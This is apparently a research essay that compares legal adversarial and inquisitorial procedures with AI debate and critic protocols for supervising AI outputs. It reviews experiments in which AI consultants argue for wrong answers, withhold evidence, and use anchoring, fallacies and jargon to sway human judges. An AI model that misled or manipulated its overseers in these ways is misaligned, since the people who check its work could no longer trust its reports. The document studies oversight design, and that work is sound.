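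## Experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial procedures

The evidence jurors can judge depends on who gathers it. In the early 1970s, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and their student Allan Lind tested whether partisan lawyers give a decision maker a better basis for a verdict than neutral ones. An AI developer faces a similar choice between using a lone AI critic, adding a second AI to argue against it, and having a neutral AI investigate.

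### Judges who expected a guilty verdict

Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) describes the team's 1972 experiment. College students had to decide whether a man had acted in lawful self-defence when he used force against someone who attacked him in a tavern. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 in his favour and 25 against him.

Half the students first heard about other cases in which this kind of force was usually unlawful, so they expected the man to be guilty. In the adversarial version, one person presented the facts against him and another presented the facts in his favour. In the inquisitorial version, one person presented all 50 facts, still in two groups.

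Students who did not already expect the defendant to be guilty reached similar verdicts under both procedures. Those who did expect guilt convicted more often under the inquisitorial procedure, in which one person presented all the facts. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the facts against the defendant.

The facts were the same in both versions, so the students were reacting to who presented them. In a 1977 review of the team's book *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what an open partisan tells them but are less critical of someone they assume to be balanced. If so, a critic's false objection may mislead judges more when the critic is labelled a "neutral reviewer" than when it is labelled an "opponent". The side that spoke last also had more influence, so a protocol that always lets the critic speak last may make its false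 objections more persuasive.

Damaska accepted the result but argued that it showed little about which procedure finds the truth. The case had no correct verdict, so the students who resisted their expectation of guilt may have been wrong. The students also had no reason to doubt the 50 facts, which made the exercise more like hearing closing arguments than weighing evidence. In the online shop, by contrast, the reviewer faced a critic whose central factual claim was false.

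The inquisitorial version also lacked a judge who questions witnesses, which Damaska considered the essential feature of that procedure. The students in both versions only listened. Because the evidence was evenly balanced, a small influence could decide the verdict. The same expectation might matter less if most of the evidence favored one side.

Damaska proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime and list everything a viewer could observe. People who had watched the film would then testify, either before a judge who questioned them directly or before a passive judge while opposing lawyers asked the questions. Some of the judges would expect guilt. Every judge would submit a list of findings, which the researchers could compare with the film.

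He expected problems with both procedures. A judge who leads the questioning needs an early theory of the case, and may then ask questions that fit it and give too little weight to answers that don't. A passive judge can wait longer before forming a theory, but cannot pursue an important question that neither lawyer wants to ask.

### Who searches for evidence

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker next studied the lawyers rather than the judge. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a similar tavern case. The students had five opportunities to buy facts with points they believed would count towards their pay, and each additional fact cost more. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

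Half the students were partisans, who each represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The others were neutral lawyers, whose task was to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled the evidence so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought supported that student's side.

| Facts that supported the student's side | Facts bought by partisans | Facts bought by neutral lawyers |
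|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Partisans searched harder than neutral lawyers when the evidence was against them, but not otherwise.

Partisans also passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, while neutral lawyers passed on roughly the mix of facts they had found. Lind and colleagues then combined the students' presentations in pairs to see what a judge would have received. The table shows the share of the presented facts that favoured one side, which in the last column is the partisan's side.

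| Share of the facts found that favoured this side | Two neutral lawyers | Two partisans | One partisan and one neutral lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | about 36% | about 33% |
| 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 60% |
| 75% | about 75% | about 64% | 88% |

Two partisans made an uneven case look closer than it was, because the one with the weaker case searched harder. A partisan with a weak case bought 27.5 facts on average when the opponent was also a partisan, and about 7 of them were favourable. One with a strong case bought 17, of which about 13 were favourable. If each presented only the favourable facts, the weaker side would supply 7 of the 20 facts presented, or 35%, close to the 36% that the researchers found. If both had bought the same number, the weaker side would have supplied 25%.

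Lind and colleagues point out that the lawyers' early evidence may be unrepresentative, in which case the extra search helps the judge by correcting for bad luck. But if the 25% figure is accurate, the judge now sees too strong a case for the weaker side. Similarly, an AI critic assigned to attack a sound program may search harder as it keeps finding nothing wrong, and the judge may then mistake a clear case for a close one.

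Pairing a partisan with a neutral lawyer tilted the evidence towards the partisan in every case, by 8 to 13 percentage points. All the pairings presented between 18 and 20 different facts, so partisanship did not give the judge more information overall.

The researchers did not test what verdicts these presentations would have produced. The students also worked in separate cubicles and could not respond to each other's evidence, so the experiment left out one of the main claimed advantages of having an opponent.

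Diamond and Zeisel objected that each student had only one case. A lawyer with dozens might neglect the weak ones and work on those that looked winnable. An AI agent that divides a fixed computing budget among many reviews could do the same, although a developer could prevent this by setting a separate budget for each review.

They also thought the inquisitorial conditions in the team's experiments were too extreme. In European courts, lawyers for both sides propose most of the evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about the choice between American and European courts than the team believed. This objection matters less for AI protocols, because a developer can build protocols as extreme as the experimental conditions.

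### Partisan questions and witnesses' memories

In *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, Sheppard and Vidmar (1980) found in two studies that lawyers can distort evidence before the judge hears it. In each study, about 50 students watched a film of a fight (Damaska's proposal also used a film). A different student, playing either a partisan or a neutral lawyer, then interviewed each witness. The witnesses testified about the fight a week after seeing it.

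Witnesses who had spoken to a partisan lawyer tended to testify in favour of that lawyer's client, although they had no stake in the outcome. Their testimony then biased judges who had not seen the film, both in their view of the facts and in whom they held responsible.

The effect depended on the lawyer's Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate other people. Partisan lawyers who scored low on this trait often obtained testimony that hurt their own clients. Sheppard and Vidmar thought that trained lawyers would be more persuasive than students, but they acknowledged that real courts may have safeguards their simulation lacked.

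Partisans can also mislead themselves. In the 1973 experiment, they passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when their opponent was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues suspected that the rivalry had made the partisans mistake bad evidence for good. Diamond and Zeisel offered another explanation, that lawyers often reveal a damaging fact themselves to soften its effect. Later work supports the general idea that partisans deceive themselves. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing a partisan role skews people's own interpretation of the evidence. Engel's survey of experiments, *Judicial Decision-Making* (2022), cites research in which people randomly assigned to one side came to favour it while believing they were impartial.

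An AI critic that asks another agent to run a test is like a lawyer interviewing a witness. It can suggest a particular answer by writing "confirm that an empty order crashes the program" instead of "report what happens with an empty order." A developer could let the critic choose what to test but standardize the wording of the request, and show the judge the original test result instead of the critic's summary.

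### When competition brings out the truth

According to economic theory, whether biased parties help a judge depends on what each side knows and whether it can prove it. Theories called persuasion games assume that a party can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, cite a 1986 result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that even an unsophisticated judge will reach a fully informed decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side wants to reveal whatever the other wants to hide.

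For example, the invented critic raised 36 objections, 16 true and 20 false. Suppose each objection claims that a program crashes on a certain input, and a test record would show whether it does. The critic tries to get the judge to reject every program, while a second AI, the defender, tries to get them all approved. The table shows how many of the 36 verdicts would be wrong.

| Who can show test records | Judge believes objections that have no record | Judge dismisses objections that have no record |
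|---|---|---|
| Both sides, for all 36 programs | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | 20 | 16 |
| Only the critic, for half the programs | 20 | 8 |
| The same, but the defender can demand the critic's records | 10 | 8 |

When both sides have every record, the critic shows the 16 crashes and the defender shows the 20 successful runs. The judge makes no mistakes and needs no skill beyond reading a record.

When nobody has a record, the critic insists that all 36 programs crash and the defender insists that none does. Both would make these claims whether or not they were true, so the judge learns nothing from either, and adding the defender doesn't help.

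In the third row, the critic has records of 8 crashes and 10 successful runs but shows only the crashes. The judge then has 28 unsupported objections, of which 20 are false. The defender cannot help because it has no access to what the critic withholds. If the defender could demand the records, it would reveal the 10 successful runs, and a judge who believes unsupported objections would make 10 mistakes instead of 20. A neutral investigator with the same power would do just as well.

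A judge sometimes doesn't need a defender. If the judge knew that the critic had tested all 36 programs, and the critic gave no record for one of them, the judge could conclude that the program had not crashed. But this requires the judge to know what the critic could have shown, and in practice a code reviewer may not know whether a critic ran the program.

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin models an arbitrator who can either investigate alone (the inquisitorial procedure) or hear from two opposing interested parties (the adversarial procedure). In this model, the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

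In a 2000 experiment, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared the two procedures when the two sides knew different things. One party deserved to win, and the other had something discrediting to hide. Under the inquisitorial procedure, a referee controlled the investigation and the parties served only as witnesses. Under the adversarial procedure, the parties controlled the evidence and the referee only decided the case.

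When only the undeserving party knew the discrediting information, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. The adversarial procedure did better when the deserving party knew enough about it to look in the right place, even without knowing the whole truth.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, then examined cases in which the decisive fact never came out, partly to test a prediction by Shin. When one party knew more than the other, the inquisitorial procedure produced more accurate decisions, contrary to Shin's prediction. Referees in the adversarial procedure were also more inclined to split the disputed amount equally. A rater who sees an AI critic give an answer 2 out of 10 and a defender give it 10 might likewise settle on 6, although the critic's objection is either true or false.

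### Experts with an incentive to lie

Boudreau and McCubbins avoided the issue of unknown verdicts by using math problems. They recruited 324 students and gave them 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each problem. Students gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank.

Some participants answered alone. Others first heard from two "experts", fellow participants to whom the researchers had shown the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly, and the other earned the same for every participant who answered wrongly. Either could lie. Everyone knew about the payments, but the participants answering did not know which expert was which.

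In theory, participants should have ignored both experts, because they could not tell which one wanted them to succeed and the experts' statements were "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that a speaker loses nothing by making and nobody can check. The researchers compared this situation with others in which lying was riskier or the experts could explain themselves.

| What the experts faced | Rise in the chance of a correct answer, compared with working alone |
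|---|---|
| Competition only | 14 points (not statistically significant) |
| A 50% chance that the researchers would correct any false answer | 23 points |
| The same, with a $1 fine for a lie they caught | 46 points |
| A $1 fine for every lie | 51 points |
| A $15 fine for every lie | 56 points |
| Three chances to give reasons and reply, with no fines | 44 points |

Blank answers counted as not correct, so some of these gains may have come from participants attempting problems they would otherwise have skipped. But participants in the conditions with safeguards or reasons also earned significantly more than those who worked alone, except where the researchers corrected half the false answers without a fine.

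Competition alone helped mainly when both experts named the right answer. Participants seem to have assumed that rivals who agreed were telling the truth. That assumption was nearly always correct, since both experts lied on only two occasions. When the experts disagreed, participants had little basis for deciding which one to believe.

The conditions with an exchange of reasons are especially relevant to AI critics. In these conditions, the expert who wanted participants to succeed always told the truth and the other always lied, so participants saw conflicting answers every time. They still did much better than people working alone. The experts were no more honest than before, so the reasons must have helped participants work out which answer was right.

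This probably worked because a good explanation of a short mathematics problem lets a reader check the answer. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) compared easy problems with hard ones, and participants who scored high on a standard mathematics test with those who scored low. When the experts gave reasons, low scorers did about as well as high scorers, but participants still did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones. An argument about a long proof may therefore help a rater less than these results suggest.

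The experts also knew the answer, unlike most AI critics, so every false statement they made was a lie, and even a $1 fine discouraged lying. A fine cannot have the same immediate effect on a critic that misreads a program, because its false objection is a mistake rather than a lie. Checking the program would still expose the mistake.

### The cost of a contest

Opponents may spend heavily to outdo each other. In an experiment published in 2022, 234 students at two Swiss universities played doctors and patients. A doctor could pay to be careful, which cut the chance of injuring the patient from 50% to 10%. An injured patient sued for 100 points, and each side decided how much to spend on the case. The side that spent more won, but the side in the right started with an advantage of 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. The larger advantage represented a judge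 who investigates and relies less on what the parties present.

When the two sides had no option to settle out of court, each spent an average of 53 points in the adversarial version and 41 in the inquisitorial one. Together, the two sides in the adversarial version spent 106 points on a dispute worth 100. When they had tried and failed to settle, each side spent more, averaging 75 points in the adversarial version and 51 in the inquisitorial one. Where settlement was possible, 51% of adversarial cases settled, compared with 44% of inquisitorial ones.

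Careful doctors won more often in the inquisitorial version, but this is weak evidence that investigation finds the truth, because the researchers built in that assumption by giving the side that was in the right a larger head start. Doctors also chose to be careful somewhat more often in that version, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the cost of care.

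Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, model a contest in which parties can exaggerate, but larger exaggerations cost them more. A judge who understands their incentives can correct for the exaggeration. If plaintiffs with a certain kind of claim always overstate their losses by $2,000, the judge can subtract $2,000. The judge reaches the right amount, but the parties have wasted money on exaggerating.

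This correction is harder to apply to an AI critic. A new user doesn't know how much the critic exaggerates, and can't subtract a fixed amount from a claim that a program crashes. The developer also has to pay for both AIs' computing, and the judge has to spend time reading their arguments, which may together outweigh the harm from a trivial bug.

### Predictions for AI critics

An AI critic rewarded only for finding fault resembles the lone partisan in the 1973 experiment. Its reports will probably be biased against the answer whether or not the answer is good, and a judge can correct for this only if they know how the critic works. The critic would probably do less harm if it had to run every program it criticises and attach the result, because the judge could then treat a missing result as a warning. If nobody can check its objections, the judge has to rely on the critic's past accuracy.

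Adding an opponent should help most when both AIs can open the same files and run the same tests, and when the judge can follow their reasons. It should help little if the AIs simply contradict each other about whether a program crashes. A sound answer may also look doubtful merely because two capable AIs are arguing about it.

Agreement between opposing AIs may be less reassuring than agreement between the experts in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment. Those experts knew the answer and had opposite incentives, so they rarely told the same lie. Two copies of one model, however, may endorse the same false objection because both misread the same line of code.

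A neutral investigator should do better than an opponent when one side holds all the evidence, provided the investigator can demand it. A neutral investigator should also give a more representative picture of the evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a neutral investigator who reports the average of the evidence with parties who each present only their most favourable piece. Neither procedure is always better in this model, because the parties know more but the investigator is neutral.

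An AI critic could time a changed program 50 times and report only the slowest run, making a harmless change look like a serious problem. An investigator would report the average, but one who already blamed the change might not look for other causes of a slowdown. The developer could have the investigator run the first tests and then let the critic and the defender each request more, much as European lawyers may question a witness after the judge has finished.

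## Giving the judge an opposing AI

In the legal experiments, opponents helped a decision maker most when both sides had the evidence and could answer each other's arguments. AI researchers have tested the same idea by having a second AI argue against the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for this, and most later experiments use simplified versions of it.

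### A debate turn by turn

The game has five steps:

1. Both AIs see a question.
2. Each AI states its answer.
3. The AIs take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most useful true information.
5. That AI wins and the other loses.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. The first AI answers Alaska and the second answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. The first AI objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. The second AI replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. The debate goes on until one AI has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

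The passport warning works like a false objection. It sounds decisive, and a judge who stopped listening there would reject the better answer. To avoid this mistake with only one critic, the judge would have to already know about the express service or think to ask.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI's best way to win is to tell the truth, because its opponent will expose anything false. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, and it may hold for some kinds of questions but not others.

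It holds very well in one of their examples, counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI correctly states that there are 25 primes up to 100, and a critic falsely objects. The first AI splits its count into 15 primes up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100, and the critic has to choose which half contains the error. The first AI then splits that half, and so on. After at most seven splits, the two AIs disagree about a single number. The critic might have to insist that 91 is prime, and the judge can divide it by 7. The judge checks one number instead of a hundred, and a false objection to a correct count always loses.

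Many objections don't break down like this. If a critic warns that a program might fail under heavy load, the defender can't settle the matter by pointing the judge to one small fact. The evidence also has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. In their small experiment, the AIs revealed pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit and could not misreport them. With six pixels, debate raised the accuracy of the judge, a simple image classifier, from 59.4% to 88.9%.

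### Early experiments with people

The first tests with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a long story. Workers did better when they also saw short passages that a writer had picked to support each answer, but adding a written argument for each answer did not help them further.

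In that experiment, people wrote the arguments, and neither writer replied to the other. The team thought the lack of replies might be why the arguments had not helped, so it added replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments answered 72% of the questions correctly and 21% incorrectly, and skipped the rest. Judges who saw only the passages answered 75% correctly and 17% incorrectly, which was not a significant difference. Judges in both experiments could look at the story itself for a short time, so they had less need of the arguments.

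Debate did better once researchers hid the story from the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, as debaters and judges. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could not invent them. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was, then either ended the debate or asked for another round for a small points penalty.

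*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used the same kind of questions but had GPT-4 Turbo do all the arguing. For each turn, the model drafted 16 arguments and the system picked the one most likely to persuade. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with consultancy |
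|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

The middle row shows no real difference between the protocols, probably because GPT-4 argued badly. It repeated quotations and was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could spot its clumsy lies but could never be sure that an honest consultant wasn't hiding something. Skilled people lied much better; judges believed dishonest human consultants 40% of the time. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the human consultants are probably the better guide to how a persuasive AI would do today.

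### What the opponent contributed

Both teams read the cases that judges got wrong. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges erred in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its case and left out the ones that would have refuted it. Judges asked questions, but when no contrary evidence appeared, they could not tell whether it didn't exist or the consultant was withholding it.

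In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence, but this helps the judge only if the opponent finds it. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the AI defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often overlooking a passage that would have disproved the other AI's claim.

The quotations mattered more than the arguments. In a separate test with AI judges, accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote. Most of the human judges who answered a questionnaire also reported relying mainly on quotations. Khan and colleagues caution that their results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence. Otherwise a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and a judge who had never seen the original could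 not dispute it.

An accurate quotation can still mislead. In the online shop example, the critic could have quoted the line that divides by the number of items and left out the check above it.

Judges also made mistakes by stopping too soon. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing sides. A review tool could prevent this by collecting a verdict only after the defender has replied to the objection.

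As Khan and colleagues made the AIs more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Being more persuasive helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, but it helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong one. This is encouraging for debate, but a good quotation can often settle the kind of questions used in the study.

### Hearing both sides without rebuttals

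Unlike consultancy, debate gives the judge a case for each answer and a reply to each case. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated these two features in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the same sort of hidden stories, with a small language model as the debater and a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| What the AI judge read | Accuracy |
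|---|---|
| The case for one answer | 68% |
| The case for each answer, read separately, with the two scores combined | 72% |
| The cases for both answers together, with no replies | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side answered the other | 77% |

Seven of the nine percentage points between debate and ordinary consultancy came from the judge hearing both sides. The other two may not be due to rebuttals, because Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters against an opponent and the consultants without one. AI judges were also just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-round ones. Either the small models were bad at rebuttal or the judges made little use of it.

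Elasky and colleagues found the same with stronger models on programming problems and puzzles. Ending the debates after the opening statements made no measurable difference to the AI judges' verdicts.

These averages may understate how much a reply can help against a false objection. Where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, which is different from defending a right answer against a false objection. An advocate who speaks before hearing the objection also cannot answer it. For example, a general defence of the shop's code might explain how it calculates the average without mentioning empty orders. Neither experiment measured how often a reply rescued a right answer from a false objection, and neither used human judges.

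In Elasky and colleagues' tests, adding a critic helped the AI judge in only three of five pairs of models. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the answers themselves much less often after hearing from a critic, and weighed its disagreement as evidence instead of testing whether it was right. Critics may therefore fail to help partly because they make judges less careful, but this explanation is tentative because the study covered only five pairs.

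### Debates about COVID-19 claims

The experiments with hidden stories used judges who had no opinion about the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a topic on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

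Each judge first called the claim true or false. Then either two copies of GPT-4o debated, arguing for opposite verdicts, or a single copy acted as a consultant and argued for one verdict. The consultant argued for the wrong verdict about half the time. The AIs cited sources that the researchers had supplied, and the judge could ask questions over three rounds before giving a final verdict. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions, while accuracy with a consultant went from 61.4% to 60.0% over another 448.

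The consultancy figure hides large changes in both directions. The table groups the sessions by whether the judge and the consultant were right.

| Judge's first verdict | Consultant argued for | Judges who were right at the end | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right verdict | 90% | 135 |
| Right | The wrong verdict | 49% | 140 |
| Wrong | The right verdict | 75% | 83 |
| Wrong | The wrong verdict | 19% | 90 |

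The second row shows misled verdicts directly. Half of the judges who had been right gave up the right verdict when a consultant argued against them. Some of these consultants attacked a true claim, as a critic does when it raises a false objection, and others defended a false one. Rahman and colleagues do not report results for the two groups separately.

Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right verdicts, and it did so without making it harder for them to correct wrong ones. Judges with mainstream views went from a right verdict to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They went from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions under both protocols, as calculated from the published figures. The benefit was greatest for judges who had been unsure. Of those who were right but not very confident at the start, 12% changed to a wrong verdict after a debate,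 compared with 41% after a consultancy.

Judges with sceptical views gained less from the opponent. They finished 4.7 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is unclear why the two groups differed.

Debate also gave judges a better sense of how sure to be. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A judge who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower is better. The average was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Judges who heard a consultant would have scored better by always stating 50% confidence, which gives a score of 0.25. Even in debates, judges tended to be overconfident.

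This comparison puts consultancy at a disadvantage because the consultant was wrong about half the time. The figures in the table imply that judges finished with the right verdict in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, a lone consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would have helped these judges more than the debate did. So adding an opponent may not improve on a critic that is usually right. This calculation is rough, since people would probably follow a consultant more readily if they knew it was usually right.

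A later experiment with human judges found a similar pattern. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it.

### Persuasive techniques in a debate

An opponent should make empty rhetoric less persuasive if judges notice when one side has answered the other's points. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether judges notice this. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. One AI accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty.

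Each debate had six turns. First, each AI described the case, choosing facts that favoured its side but accusing nobody. Each then argued that its suspect was guilty, and finally each answered the other. Both AIs had read the story, but the judges had not. The researchers told the AIs not to make up facts.

In most of the debates, one AI used a persuasive technique in its argument and rebuttal:

- **Anchoring:** it arranged its case so that information the judge had met early would dominate.
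- **Fallacies:** it used faulty reasoning, such as presenting two possibilities as the only ones.
- **Jargon:** it used technical or legal language that added nothing to the argument.
- **Extra length:** it wrote more and included an additional supporting reason.

Either the AI accusing the culprit or the AI accusing the innocent suspect used the technique, while the other side's turns stayed the same as in the ordinary debate. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the technique, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. If judges would otherwise have split evenly, a side using one of these techniques would win about 59% of the verdicts.

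The shift was in the same direction for all four techniques, from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for extra length. None of the four results was statistically significant alone, because few people saw each technique. The experiment shows that the techniques worked as a group, but not which of them worked. Even a significant result for extra length would be hard to interpret, because those debates also contained another reason to believe the side.

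How the researchers selected the debates probably made the effect larger. Before showing a debate to people, they gave it to six AI judges. They kept it only if the technique moved at least one judge towards the side that used it and moved none away. Otherwise they generated a new version. This resembles training a critic, or selecting its arguments, to win over an AI judge, but an ordinary critic that happens to write long, technical comments might have less influence.

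The ban on invented facts could have affected the result in either direction. A critic that can falsely claim that a program crashes has a more powerful way to mislead the judge than jargon. But a false claim also gives the opponent something definite to disprove. In these debates, both sides mostly disputed how to interpret true facts, which is closer to arguing over whether a flaw matters than over whether it exists.

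Few judges noticed the techniques. When asked after their verdict, 30% correctly named the side that had used one, and 11% identified the technique. Judges who correctly named that side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting a technique may have made people resist it, or people who already disbelieved one side may have been quicker to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 1972 tavern experiment, however, the side that spoke last had more influence. The newer result is weak evidence about speaking order because there were only four stories, and each always used the same order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of them, and those culprits may have been easier to identify.

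These figures also show that the judges did little better than guessing overall. Khan and colleagues' judges did much better with verified quotations that could often settle the question. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference among the judges who explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. This doesn't prove that focusing on physical evidence made them more accurate, since more skilled judges may look for it anyway.

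### When an opponent can expose a false objection

An opposing AI can search for evidence that a judge would otherwise have to find alone. When the critic warns that an empty order will crash the shop's program, the opposing AI can quote the check that rejects empty orders. The judge can then compare two short passages of code instead of deciding which AI sounds more expert. In the consultancies that went wrong, judges often failed to uncover evidence that one side had left out, which suggests that this is where they most need help.

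The defender cannot help if it misses the check or shares the critic's misreading, or if the reviewer cannot follow the reply. For example, in a dispute over whether two threads could interfere with each other, a reviewer who doesn't understand threads may judge the arguments by their length or jargon, and could then accept a false objection that the defender answered correctly.

An opponent that must always dispute the critic can also do harm, because it will argue against true objections. Suppose it persuades a judge to dismiss six more of the invented critic's 20 false objections, but also six of the 16 true ones. The judge makes as many errors as before but accepts flawed work more often. Most of the published experiments report accuracy for true and false objections together, so they don't show how often an opponent talks people out of a sound criticism.

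A developer could let the defender concede objections. Suppose it concedes 14 of the 16 true objections and 4 of the 20 false ones, and disputes the rest. A judge who acts only on the objections the defender concedes would accept 6 flawed answers and reject 4 good ones, making 10 errors instead of the 14 made without any AI. A defender that disputes every objection gives the judge no such signal. A defender that shares all the critic's misreadings would concede all 36 objections, and the judge would make 24 errors, as many as with the critic alone.

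## Requiring evidence the judge can check

If a critic and a defender misread the same line of code, the judge can't rely on their agreement, but running the program will still show whether the objection is true. A developer can therefore require the critic to attach evidence to each objection. The evidence is useful if the judge can check it more easily than the objection itself. For example, testing an input that the critic says will crash a program is quicker than reading the whole program.

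In the economic models described earlier, competing parties reliably inform a judge only when they can prove their claims. What counts as proof depends on the task, and some kinds of evidence let the judge detect false objections that other kinds don't reveal.

### One false objection and four requirements

Suppose the online shop uses this Python function, which receives a list of the prices in an order:

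```
1  def average_price(prices):
2      if not prices: return None
3      total = 0
4      for price in prices:
5          total += price
6      return total / len(prices)
```

Line 2 checks whether the list is empty. If it is, the function stops there and returns None, Python's value for "no result". The critic objects that an empty order will make line 6 divide by zero and crash.

| Requirement | What the critic could attach | Does this expose the false objection? |
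|---|---|---|
| An exact quotation | Line 6, copied correctly | No, because the quotation leaves out line 2 |
| A source passage | The Python manual's warning that dividing by zero causes an error | No, because the warning is true but doesn't apply here |
| A counterexample | An empty list | Yes, if the reviewer follows it as far as line 2 |
| A failing test | A test that runs the function on an empty list | Yes, because the function returns None and doesn't crash |

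A quotation requirement works better against other false objections. Software can search the file for the quoted words, so a critic could no longer cite a line that doesn't exist. The software could also display the whole function around each quotation. This would show the reviewer line 2, but the reviewer would still have to notice it.

A counterexample has to be specific, because a reviewer can't test a claim like "some unusual orders will crash". Running the counterexample is also safer than tracing it by hand, since hand-tracing led one critic in Elasky and colleagues' work to report a wrong output.

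Even a failing test can mislead the reviewer. The critic could write a test that expects the average price of an empty order to be 0. The test would fail because the function returns None, but that would not show that None is wrong. The reviewer would have to find out what the rest of the shop's software expects. The test also has to run on the real program. Otherwise, the critic could copy lines 3 to 6 into the test, leave out line 2, and cause a crash in code that the shop doesn't use.

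### Fact-checkers with an AI assistant

If people don't know how to interpret checkable evidence, it may help them less than a clear explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind compared the two. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

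The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, since a developer could let the AI decide the others. The assistant was correct on 60.5% of them. The researchers divided the workers into ten groups of about 72 people, and most groups saw a different part of the assistant's output. The table shows seven of the groups.

| What workers saw | Their accuracy when the assistant was right | Their accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
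|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| The overall verdict | Significantly higher | No significant change |
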